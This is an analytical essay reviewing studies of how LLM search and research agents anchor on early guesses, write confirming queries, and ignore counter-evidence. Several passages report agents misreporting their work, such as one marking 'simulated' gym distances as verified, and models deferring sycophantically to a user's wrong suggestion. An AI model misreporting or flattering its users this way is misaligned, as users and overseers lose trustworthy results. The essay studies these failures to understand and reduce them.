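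Three people tried to solve each question by web search, and the researchers discarded any that one of them solved within 30 minutes. Checkers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and rejected a question if they found substitutes for all its recent pages. In a separate comparison, human searchers solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, and took about the same time on both sets.

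Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts. The same models had averaged between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. Fan and colleagues describe the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the drops in their own scores range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0.

They attribute the drop to the loss of remembered answers, but this can't be the full explanation. MiniMax M2.5 had answered nearly twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory as GLM 5.1, yet its score fell slightly less on the new benchmark, by 32.4 points against 34.1. Models also have less background knowledge of recent, obscure events. If a model's training data didn't cover the companies, products or people in a question, it will have more trouble writing good queries, even when it wouldn't have remembered the answer anyway. This probably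 affects human searchers less, because they seldom know the obscure details in either benchmark.

The rankings changed less than the paper's summary suggests. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp, but the four closed-weight models (GPT 5.4, Seed 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) took the top four places on LiveBrowseComp. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

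Search length is better evidence for the researchers' view. On BrowseComp, agents finished a distinct group of questions in very few turns, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer and only had to check it. On LiveBrowseComp, this group largely disappeared. Quick checking is efficient when the suspicion is correct, but a benchmark with many such questions is a poor measure of how well an agent finds what it doesn't know. Fan and colleagues also want training rewards that favour discovery over guessing and checking.

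### Why agents that miss the key document are nearly always wrong

A second study of BrowseComp-Plus seems to contradict the closed-book scores. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on all 830 questions with the same search engine and scaffold. Human annotators had marked documents as "gold" if they contained enough to work out the answer. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. The agents that did were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

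Both studies tested GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If these models can answer more than a fifth of the questions from memory, one might expect them to be right more than 2.2% of the time when they fail to find the document.

The most likely explanation is that remembering the answer helps an agent find the document. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 25 out of 100 questions. It searches for the remembered names and finds the gold document for 24 of the 25. It finds the document for another 45 questions by following clues, and misses it for the remaining 31. It remembered the answer to only one of those 31, so its accuracy on them is at most about 3%, even though it could have answered 25 of the 100 questions with no tools.

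In the experiment with the removed documents, an agent that remembered the answer could not find support for it however good its query was, and accuracy fell to between 2.3% and 9.4%, not far from the 2.2% here. In both studies, agents that searched and found no support rarely gave the right answer, even if the model might have given it without tools. Some of the remaining difference from closed-book accuracy comes from scoring, since the closed-book test gave each model four chances and told it to guess.

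The 2.2% is better understood as a limit on how often an agent still answers correctly after its search has failed. Liu and colleagues treat it as a limit on how much agents can answer from memory, though they acknowledge that their measure can't separate skill in writing queries from "knowledge-informed querying". One could separate the two by checking whether the query that first retrieved the gold document already contained the answer.

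Poor queries caused many of the failures. For five of the six agents, 52% to 64% of errors came from runs that never found a gold document, and in most of these runs the agent found no relevant document at all. All six agents used the same search engine, but the average share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 78.7% for GLM 5.1. When agents disagreed on a question, those that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average, probably because agents keep searching when they are failing.

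One of these failures looks like premature commitment. The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho, and the clues included the state's population growth and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the answer could lie outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 also guessed, but it tested a series of states and capitals against the clues and arrived at Idaho. The two agents made almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37.

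On another question, Kimi K2.6 failed after 90 searches. It kept guessing at a game and a life skill, including "Animal Crossing" and "patience", and never identified the author it needed. GLM 5.1 added and dropped clues until it found the author, and solved the question in 37 searches. Many of the queries in both cases would probably count as model-originated, including those that led Kimi K2.6 to Idaho. The difference in the bird question was that Kimi K2.6 dropped guesses that the clues ruled out.

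### What search logs can show

Benchmark questions are unusual, so it would help to know how agents search in ordinary use. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions. To find out whether agents build their queries from what they have retrieved, they defined the context-driven term adoption rate, or CTAR:

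CTAR = (new query terms that appear in the retrieved text) / (all new query terms)

A term is new if it was not in the previous query, and the measure ignores common words such as "the". Suppose an agent investigating the Stellenbrook Symposium searches for "Stellenbrook Symposium 2003 director", retrieves a document that names Maren Morrow, and then searches for "Maren Morrow Stellenbrook appointment". The new terms are "Maren", "Morrow" and "appointment". If the document contains only the first two, CTAR is 2/3.

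On average, 54.35% of new query terms appeared in text the agent had retrieved earlier in the session, and 48.54% appeared in the results of the latest search alone. The rate was 78.35% when the agent narrowed its query, 69.59% when it moved to another aspect of the topic, 52.95% when it broadened the query, and 20.92% when it nearly repeated itself. The figure for repeats is low partly because the formula gives a score of zero to queries with no new terms. Without the repeats, the overall average would be about 70%.

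That looks more favourable than the finding that over half of queries start from the model's own ideas, but the two measures count different things. CTAR counts any matching word, even if the agent already had it in mind, and retrieved pages are long enough to produce some matches by chance. In the Stellenbrook example, an agent that first read Morrow's name in the results and an agent that had favoured Morrow from the start would both score 2/3. The score can also be too low, because an agent gets no credit for paraphrasing what it has read.

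The logs are least informative about the first query, where an answer chosen before the search might be easiest to see. CTAR compares each query with earlier ones, so it can't score the first. A name in that query might come from the model's memory or from the user's question, which the logs don't include. The logs also omit the agent's identity, reasoning and final answer. Experiments with planted hypotheses avoid the uncertainty about where a name came from, because the researchers know who suggested it.

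Stalled searches do show up in the logs. Of the sessions that Ning and colleagues classified, 89% were fact-seeking, and in these, near-repeats rose to 42.68% of query changes by the ninth step. Agents rarely broadened a query in any type of session. This pattern could occur because an agent is fixed on one idea or because it has run out of ideas.

### Why guessing first can improve a search

A guessed answer can improve a search even when it contains mistakes. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings. Many search systems turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. This can work poorly because a short question doesn't look much like the passage that answers it. HyDE uses a language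 model to write a passage answering the question, then searches for real documents that resemble that passage.

The method can average several invented passages together with the original question:

v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

Here q is the question, d₁ to d_N are the invented passages, f is the program that turns text into a vector, and v is the vector used for the search. An invented passage about the Stellenbrook Symposium might name the wrong director but would also mention a symposium, an appointment and a year, as the real document probably does. Gao and colleagues expected that converting the passages to vectors would filter out many of the false details.

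Compared with searching on the question alone, HyDE raised a search system's score on a standard measure of ranking quality from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100 on a set of web search questions from 2019, and from 42.1 to 57.9 on the 2020 set. The invented passage affects only which documents the system retrieves, so a false detail in it doesn't become evidence for the answer. But in an agent, a guess written into the reasoning can also influence how the model reads the documents.

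Later work suggests that HyDE benefits a good deal from what the model already knows. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested it on three fact-checking datasets with seven language models. They divided the claims by whether the invented passage contained a sentence that followed from the real evidence. On Fever, searching on the claim alone found 26.8% of the relevant evidence in the top five results. HyDE with GPT-4o-mini found 40.0% when the passage contained such a sentence and 23.4% when it didn't. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the figures were 55.1%, 68.4% and 50.8%, in the same order.

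Yoon and colleagues conclude that the method helps consistently only when the model already knows the relevant facts. But they compared the method's results on each group of claims with the ordinary search's average over all claims. The claims whose evidence the model couldn't reproduce may be harder to search for, with or without a guess. Testing whether a bad guess does harm would require comparing the two methods on those claims alone.

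### Answering instead of reading

An agent can also answer from memory without searching at all, which is often reasonable. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that responses scored higher on every quality measure when the agent had chosen not to search. The paper takes this as a sign that models are good at judging when they can rely on memory, but the prompts that needed no search may also have been easier. The smaller models that Cheng and colleagues tested often skipped searches they needed.

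Relying on memory is a mistake when the task is to report what a document contains. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, look up entries in a paged store. The model had to read a table of contents, then the contents of a section, then the right page, and submit the value it found there. The entries were random strings, numbered integers or encyclopedia facts about English words.

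With 200 entries, the model was right 95% of the time on random strings and 100% on integers, but only 27% on encyclopedia facts. In 22 of the 30 encyclopedia runs it used up its allowance of 100,000 tokens, and in more than half of the runs it never opened a page. Mainen argues that the familiar subject matter prompted the model to produce facts from memory, which competed with the instruction to look them up.

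Familiarity can't have been the only cause. When a single table of contents led straight to the page, the same model got 100% of the encyclopedia look-ups right with the same number of entries. The model also read the page every time for the integers, even though they were easy to predict (item 247 had the value 247). The failure seems to require both familiar content and a longer procedure for reaching it. Mainen repeated parts of the study with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, and it made no errors. But those results were reported only for random strings, for which the model has no remembered answer that could compete with the one on the page.

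## How an early guess steers queries and tests

Even an agent that searches may learn very little, because its query can return much the same pages whether or not its guess is right. Most of the queries that Fan and colleagues traced began in the model's own reasoning, but this is a problem only when the query tests the model's guess poorly.

### How much a confirming query can show

Suppose an agent gives its guess an even chance of being right, types the guess into a search engine and finds a page that supports it. The value of that page depends on how often the same search would have found support for a wrong guess. If supportive pages appear 90% of the time when the guess is true and 80% of the time when it is false, Bayes' rule gives:

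P(guess true | supportive page) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The agent's belief should move from 50% to about 53%. If the query found support for only 20% of false guesses, the same page should move it to about 82%.

Thirteen independent weak pages would be needed to match one strong page. An agent that mistook weak pages for strong ones would be 99% sure after reading three of them, when it should be 59% sure. When the guess is wrong, the weak query exposes the mistake by returning no support only one time in five, compared with four in five for the better query.

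*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl et al., 2026) gives a constructed medical example. A patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. An examiner who suspects migraine or tension headache asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. Many people with inflamed arteries are also stressed and look at screens, so those answers hardly distinguish arteritis from a tension headache. Questions about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision would have distinguished them.

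### A wrong name from the user

Xiao and Yu tested how a guess affects a search by planting one in the user's message. They ran each model on the same 200 fictional collections, similar to the Stellenbrook one, with and without the planted guess, and compared the runs.

In one collection, the agent is asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and three later documents name Maren Corvane. The user either asks only the question or also tentatively suggests Corvane. The agent has eight tool calls, and each search or opened document uses one.

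Here the documents that name Vantiel are counter-evidence, meaning they support an answer other than the planted one. Xiao and Yu recorded separately whether a search listed any counter-evidence in its results, whether the agent opened any of it, and whether the final answer was right. They ran ten models but left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because it often returned empty responses, more often in some conditions than in others.

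Each pair of percentages in the table gives the rate without a planted hypothesis, then the rate with a wrong one. The last column counts wrong answers that mention the planted name, and covers only runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Surfaced counter-evidence | Opened it | Gave the planted name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
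| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
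| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |

The wrong name had no detectable effect on three of the Claude models. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the results were precise enough to rule out a change of more than five points in either direction. The other six models lost between 15.2 and 43.5 points, mostly by giving wrong answers rather than by declining to choose.

The two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, went wrong by writing one-sided queries. When the user suggested a wrong name, Luna included it in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and Sol in 68%, up from 15%. The share of Luna's searches that returned more documents for the wrong candidate than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%. Both models opened nearly all the counter-evidence they received, and they seldom gave the suggested name after reading it. Most of their wrong answers therefore agreed with the documents they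 had read.

Qwen3-Next's searches still surfaced counter-evidence in two thirds of runs, but it opened that evidence in only 39% of those runs, compared with 77% when the user suggested nothing. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the counter-evidence and were still more likely to give the planted name. Even without a suggestion, MiniMax gave that name in 23% of the runs where it opened the counter-evidence, so some of its errors come from a general difficulty with conflicting documents.

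### What a planted name can and cannot test

When the planted name was correct, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points. Luna gained the most, and it had also lost the most (43.5 points) when the name was wrong. On these figures, suggestions improve Luna's overall accuracy only if users are right more than about 59% of the time (43.5 / (43.5 + 30.5) = 0.59).

In another condition, the agent had to state its own initial hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was large enough to detect. A model learned nothing about the Tannerholt Meridian Tables in training, so its guess is close to arbitrary, and it has little reason to defend it. A name it did learn in training could affect the search quite differently, so these results don't establish that an agent's own guesses are harmless. Xiao and Yu also caution that self-generated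 and user-supplied guesses differ in content and correctness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who made the guess.

They also say that the losses could come from trust in the user or from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the people they talk to. Some trust is reasonable, because a person who asks about an obscure book may know something about it. But the user in this experiment expressed doubt and asked for a check, and a search that returns only documents naming Corvane is a weak check.

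The search tool may also account for part of the effect. It ranks documents by matching words, so a model that merely repeats the user's wording will retrieve documents that contain the suggested name, even if it has no preference for that answer. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. They also deliberately gave the two sets of documents different vocabularies, which let them classify each search by the documents it returned. On the open web, pages about rival answers usually share many words, so a search that repeats a name might miss less of the opposing evidence.

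### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then added a sentence to the instructions of six models, while keeping the wrong name in the user's message. In one version, they told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. In the other, they told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points relative to runs without the added sentence.

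| Model | Search against the hypothesis: opened counter-evidence | Search against the hypothesis: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
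| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

Telling Sol to search for evidence against its hypothesis restored nearly all the accuracy it had lost. Telling the GPT-5.6 models to read both sides helped them only about half as much, perhaps because that instruction applies to candidates the agent has already seen. An agent that puts Corvane's name in every query may never see Vantiel.

Opening more counter-evidence didn't always improve accuracy. When told to search against its hypothesis, MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The paper doesn't establish why. The instruction may backfire when the agent already favours the right answer, because it then looks for the three documents that name the wrong author. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points with hardly any change in what it opened. The instruction may have changed how it weighed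 the documents, or how willing it was to choose an answer, since it had declined to name anyone in 22% of runs with a wrong suggestion.

Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, but the results suggest that developers should find out where an agent loses the evidence before choosing a remedy. They should also check the agent's final answers as well as how many opposing documents it opens.

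### Search results and past work as starting points

An early guess can also come from the first search result. In the Stellenbrook experiment, the agent had just enough tool calls to search once and read one document for each of two candidates. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of the two documents in the search results. Putting the wrong document first raised the share of runs that ended with the wrong name by 7.6 to 66.0 percentage points in nine models. The direction of the effect in the tenth model, Fable 5, was uncertain because some responses were missing.

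Opus 5 had resisted the user's wrong suggestions, but it was among the models affected here, with a rise of 26.0 points. When the wrong document came first, it opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. When the researchers instead put the full text of all the relevant documents in the prompt, they detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next. That version also removed the need to open documents, so the contrast can't be attributed to searching alone.

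In a third experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of unproductive searches. For example, one question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded, and the agent's context begins with ten search steps about the organising committee, which don't lead to the answer. Xiao and Yu compared this with an equally long history of irrelevant searches, and counted how often the agent later made at least one search that mostly returned documents from the productive route. That rate was lower with the unproductive history than with the irrelevant one in eight of nine models, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of them and by 63.5 in Qwen3-Next. Qwen3-Next made such a search in every run with no history, in 87% of runs with the irrelevant history and in 23.5% with the unproductive one.

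People who stick with a failing course of action often do so partly because they feel responsible for it. The researchers found no sign of this in the models. Telling a model that a previous assistant had done the same work made no detectable difference to how often it switched, so the content of the earlier searches appears to matter more than who ran them.

### Choosing tests in rule games

Games like Wason's make it easier to judge each test because there are no search results to interpret. In the version by Jhaveri and colleagues, a model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule. It then alternates between stating its current guess and proposing three new numbers, for 45 rounds. It receives feedback on whether each set fits the rule, but not on its guesses. A test counts as confirming if the proposed numbers fit the guess the model has just stated.

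The comparison covered eight models from 2024 and 2025, three of which played both with and without written reasoning, making eleven entries in total. Between 58% and 88% of their tests were confirming. Success ranged from 6% of games for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that made fewer confirming tests tended to find more rules.

Some of these confirming tests could still expose a mistake, as Klayman and Ha would have expected. One game starts with 97, 67, 37. Suppose the rule is that all three numbers are prime, and the model guesses that they only have to be positive. The numbers 8, 6, 4 fit that guess, and the answer "no" refutes it. The games include narrow rules like this one as well as broad ones, so the percentage of confirming tests is higher than the percentage of tests that couldn't have proved the model wrong.

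Written reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its share of confirming tests also rose, from 67% to 88%. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gains from reasoning didn't come from less biased testing.

Their prompting experiments are better evidence that the choice of tests matters. One prompt, Think-in-Opposites, asked the model to pick a feature of the example and try numbers with the opposite feature. Another, Dual-Goal, asked it to find two rules, one for sets labelled "DAX" and one for all the others, labelled "MED". For the six entries with written reasoning, average success across both prompts rose from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

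Klayman and Ha discuss an earlier experiment in which the DAX and MED labels greatly improved people's results on Wason's task, even though those participants made even fewer tests that they expected to fail. They treated MED as a separate hypothesis and looked for examples of it, each of which also tested the limits of the DAX rule. Similarly, it should work for a search agent to look for support for a rival answer instead of trying to refute the one it favours. Some agent designs do this by keeping several hypotheses open.

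Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on tests written under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, so that the models would test this way without the prompt. Qwen3-8B's success nearly tripled when it learned from the larger Qwen3-32B. Versions trained on their own prompted tests also did better in a different game, in which players work out which objects switch on a machine, though the prompt helped more. When models could retry competition maths problems after being told their answer was wrong, the trained 8B version eventually solved 60%, compared with 33% for the original. The trained 32B version showed no statistically significant gain in maths.

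### Newer models and narrow guesses

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses a game designed so that a model's first guess will usually be too narrow. The model sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis. All are vertebrates, but the hidden category is animals in general. As in Wason's task, testing more examples that fit the guess can't reveal the mistake, so the model has to try one that doesn't fit, such as an insect.

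The researchers ran twelve models on 100 such games. For the models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were confirming, and the best of these models, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41% of the games. Some of the reasoning models made a much smaller share of confirming tests, such as GPT-5.2-Chat, which made 27% and solved 75% of the games. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the share of confirming tests and success was −0.78. Not all language models therefore rely mostly on confirming tests, although this game also differs from the number game in its subject and instructions.

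Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify how each guess related to the hidden category, to find out whether the tests could have worked. For nearly every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half the turns. The share of tests that refuted the current guess ranged from 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, and was much higher in models that made fewer confirming tests.

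Models failed by considering the wrong kind of rule as well as by testing rules poorly. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about spelling, such as that all the items start with the same letter. A model can rigorously test and reject a rule of the wrong kind and still be no closer to the answer.

Confirming tests help in some settings. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) studied a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses as small programs. Choosing the test that was most informative in theory could produce examples that the model had trouble explaining with any program, while confirming tests led to faster learning of simple concepts.

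### Questions that follow the first diagnosis

A medical consultation is closer to what a research agent does, because each answer affects what to ask next. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) had language models act as doctors and interview simulated patients with up to four conditions at once. The model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, can ask up to 20 questions, and chooses from a list of possible diagnoses. Its instructions are to keep investigating after finding one likely diagnosis.

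The opening complaint usually came from the patient's most severe condition, which a doctor has good reason to pursue first. To account for this, the researchers picked 54 cases in which the patient had another condition of equal severity. They examined 216 consultations by four open models. After every question, they gave the transcript so far to a language model in a fresh call and had it list the diagnoses the transcript supported. They withheld the doctor's own hypotheses from this model, so that its list measured the evidence the doctor had collected.

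The reader listed the opening diagnosis more often than the equally severe alternative, by 8 percentage points at the start and by 16 when the doctor stopped asking questions. Kesmen and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the doctor's choice of questions. The opening diagnosis first appeared on the reader's list after a median of four questions, and the alternative after eleven. In 46% of consultations, the alternative never appeared before the doctor stopped.

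How much the gap widens is uncertain, because the 95% interval is 3 to 13 points at the start and 2 to 29 points at the end. The reader also always sees the opening complaint first, so it may itself be biased towards the diagnosis the complaint suggests.

A more controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. The researchers created 195 patients with two equally severe conditions and ran each consultation twice, opening once with three findings from one condition and once with three from the other. GPT-5.6 named the opening condition 65% of the time and the other 32%. For Gemma-4, the figures were 58% and 41%. The patient's record was the same both times, so the opening must have caused the difference. The three findings gave the opening condition a head start, but the doctor had 20 questions in which to find the other. The early guess was correct in these consultations because the patient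 had both conditions, and the harm came from what the doctor missed while pursuing it.

GPT-5.6's questions changed little between patients when they should have changed. Kesmen and colleagues paired patients who had one respiratory disease with patients who had the same disease and opening complaint but also a second disease. GPT-5.6 chose its questions from a fixed menu. The researchers compared it with a decision tree, a simple program trained to choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the full set of diagnoses. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets), the first five questions to the two patients in a pair overlapped by an average of 0.73 for GPT-5.6 and 0.66 for the tree.

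They also measured how much information the answers provided in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For patients with two diseases, the tree's questions yielded an average of 0.53 bits each, compared with 0.26 for the same number of questions from GPT-5.6. For patients with one disease, the averages were 0.42 and 0.27. The tree was trained on thousands of patients from the same simulator, so some of the difference reflects what it had learned about which symptoms occur together there. But only the tree's questions became more informative when there was a second disease to find.

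## Evidence that is found but does not change the answer

An agent can write a good query, open the right document and still give the wrong answer it started with. In the fictional worlds that Xiao and Yu built, three models often repeated the wrong name the user had given, even after opening a document that contradicted it. Such cases are hard to judge from outside, because an agent may be right to set a result aside if it knows something that makes the result implausible. It may also have misunderstood the result or lost it in a long log, and those problems need different fixes than a reluctance to reconsider does.

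### Results that agents never use

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how agents handle their own results, with more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating a material, mostly require following a known procedure. In others, the agent has to uncover something hidden, for example by adding reagents to identify the ions in a solution or by working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling.

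To study the reasoning, the researchers turned logs into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments. In a second pass, it drew arrows between them, for example from a result to the judgement it informed, or from a hypothesis to the revised version that replaced it. The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns. They counted a result as ignored evidence if no arrow led from it to a later step.

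In 68% of the logs, the agent ignored evidence at least once, and in 26% it changed its hypothesis in response to a refutation. It left a hypothesis untested in 53% and never updated a belief in 71%. It ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

In one log, Sonnet 4.5 suspected that an unknown molecule was a particular isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but two messages later it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

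The 68% is the share of logs with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignored. If an agent has a 5% chance of leaving any given result unused, 64% of logs with 20 results will contain at least one unused result. The share was higher in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that required forming hypotheses (60%). It was also higher for Sonnet 4.5 (81%) than for GPT-OSS-120B (35%), even though Sonnet 4.5 performed best, but Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls and so had more results to leave unused. Some unused results are harmless, because the labelling rules count every tool response as evidence, which would include a confirmation that a file was saved.

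The labelling model was also instructed to leave out any arrow that was uncertain, and a missing arrow can make a result look ignored. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels in a sample of 25 logs, but this kind of check catches wrong labels better than missing ones. The rates come from a sample of ReAct logs (the appendix mentions 626), not from all 25,000 runs. One passage in the appendix gives rates of refutation-driven revision of 4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, while the accompanying table gives 41% and 21%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain.

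Ríos-García and colleagues also counted premature commitment, which they define as committing to a hypothesis without testing it first. It appeared in only 5% to 11% of logs, depending on the model. Their graphs are better evidence that agents handle results carelessly than that agents are attached to an early answer.

Another experiment comes closer to testing for attachment. The researchers took tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and started new runs from the log of an earlier failed run, with only its last step or two removed. In the spectra and ion tasks, success fell to 12% or less. The new runs had the earlier results in context, but also the earlier reasoning about them. In the ion task, part of the drop may simply be because each repeated test uses up some of a limited sample.

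In a statistical model of task success, the underlying language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. Both scaffolds were basic loops, so the comparison doesn't show whether a stricter scaffold could fix the problem.

Audits of failed runs show similar behaviour in other kinds of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 68 failed runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 of the 68 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem,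 so the same loop returned in another form. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), an audit of 100 failed episodes found 21 in which the agent ran a check that printed the violation but made no edit in response across all four submissions.

An audit of failed runs alone makes agents look worse than they are, because it leaves out every run in which the agent noticed a contradiction and recovered. *ACED-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents gather and use causal evidence, found that the final answer was correct in 91% of runs that reached strong evidence for the right answer. A third of the failed runs had also reached such evidence. For example, if 100 runs reached strong evidence, 9 of them would fail, and those 9 would be a third of 27 failures in total. Someone who read only the 27 failed logs would find that the agent had strong evidence but answered wrongly in a third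 of them, and would miss the 91 runs in which the agent used such evidence correctly.

### Changing the evidence behind an answer

A log can't establish whether a result influenced the answer, since an agent may describe a careful analysis and then answer from memory. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this by changing the data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in each of many cells. For each question they chose a statistic that identifies the answer the data support. Then they prepared three edited versions of the files:

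- A null edit shuffles the cells and genes and renames identifiers, so the data still support the original answer.
- A withdrawal removes the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- A reversal makes the data support a different option.

They recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit worked. They also cleaned the files' metadata, because one agent had discovered a swap from an old file name during development. Each run started fresh with the same prompt and no web access.

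One question was which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When the file no longer contained that gene, Claude Opus 5.5 noted its absence and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In the reversed version, the values for PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, were swapped in every cell. Eleven of the 16 runs on that version still ended with PECAM1 as the answer.

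The table gives results for all 18 questions as percentages. The last column shows what Zhang and Li call evidence-grounded accuracy. A run counts toward it only if it is correct on the original data, the paired run changes its answer or reports the gap when the evidence is withdrawn, and another run switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Reported the withdrawal | Followed the reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
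|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |

Null edits changed the Claude models' answers no more often than rerunning the same question did, so the changes after other edits reflect the evidence rather than chance. After a withdrawal, 35% of Claude runs reported that the question could not be answered from the data, and 84% of those gave the original answer anyway. After a reversal, 61% switched to the new answer and 30% kept the old one.

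The withdrawal result is partly due to the format, because the agent had to choose one of the listed options and could often rule out the others. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the Claude models chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never when the data were intact. The credit they received for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%.

Keeping the answer after a reversal is harder to excuse, but prior knowledge can sometimes justify it. PECAM1 is a standard marker for endothelial cells, and the question asks what the researchers used. Suppose an agent puts the chance that PAX7 is really the marker at 1 in 100,000, and the chance that somebody swapped the two labels in the file at 1 in 1,000. Both explanations predict the same numbers, so the data leave the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of a labelling error. The agent should keep PECAM1 and warn the user about the file.

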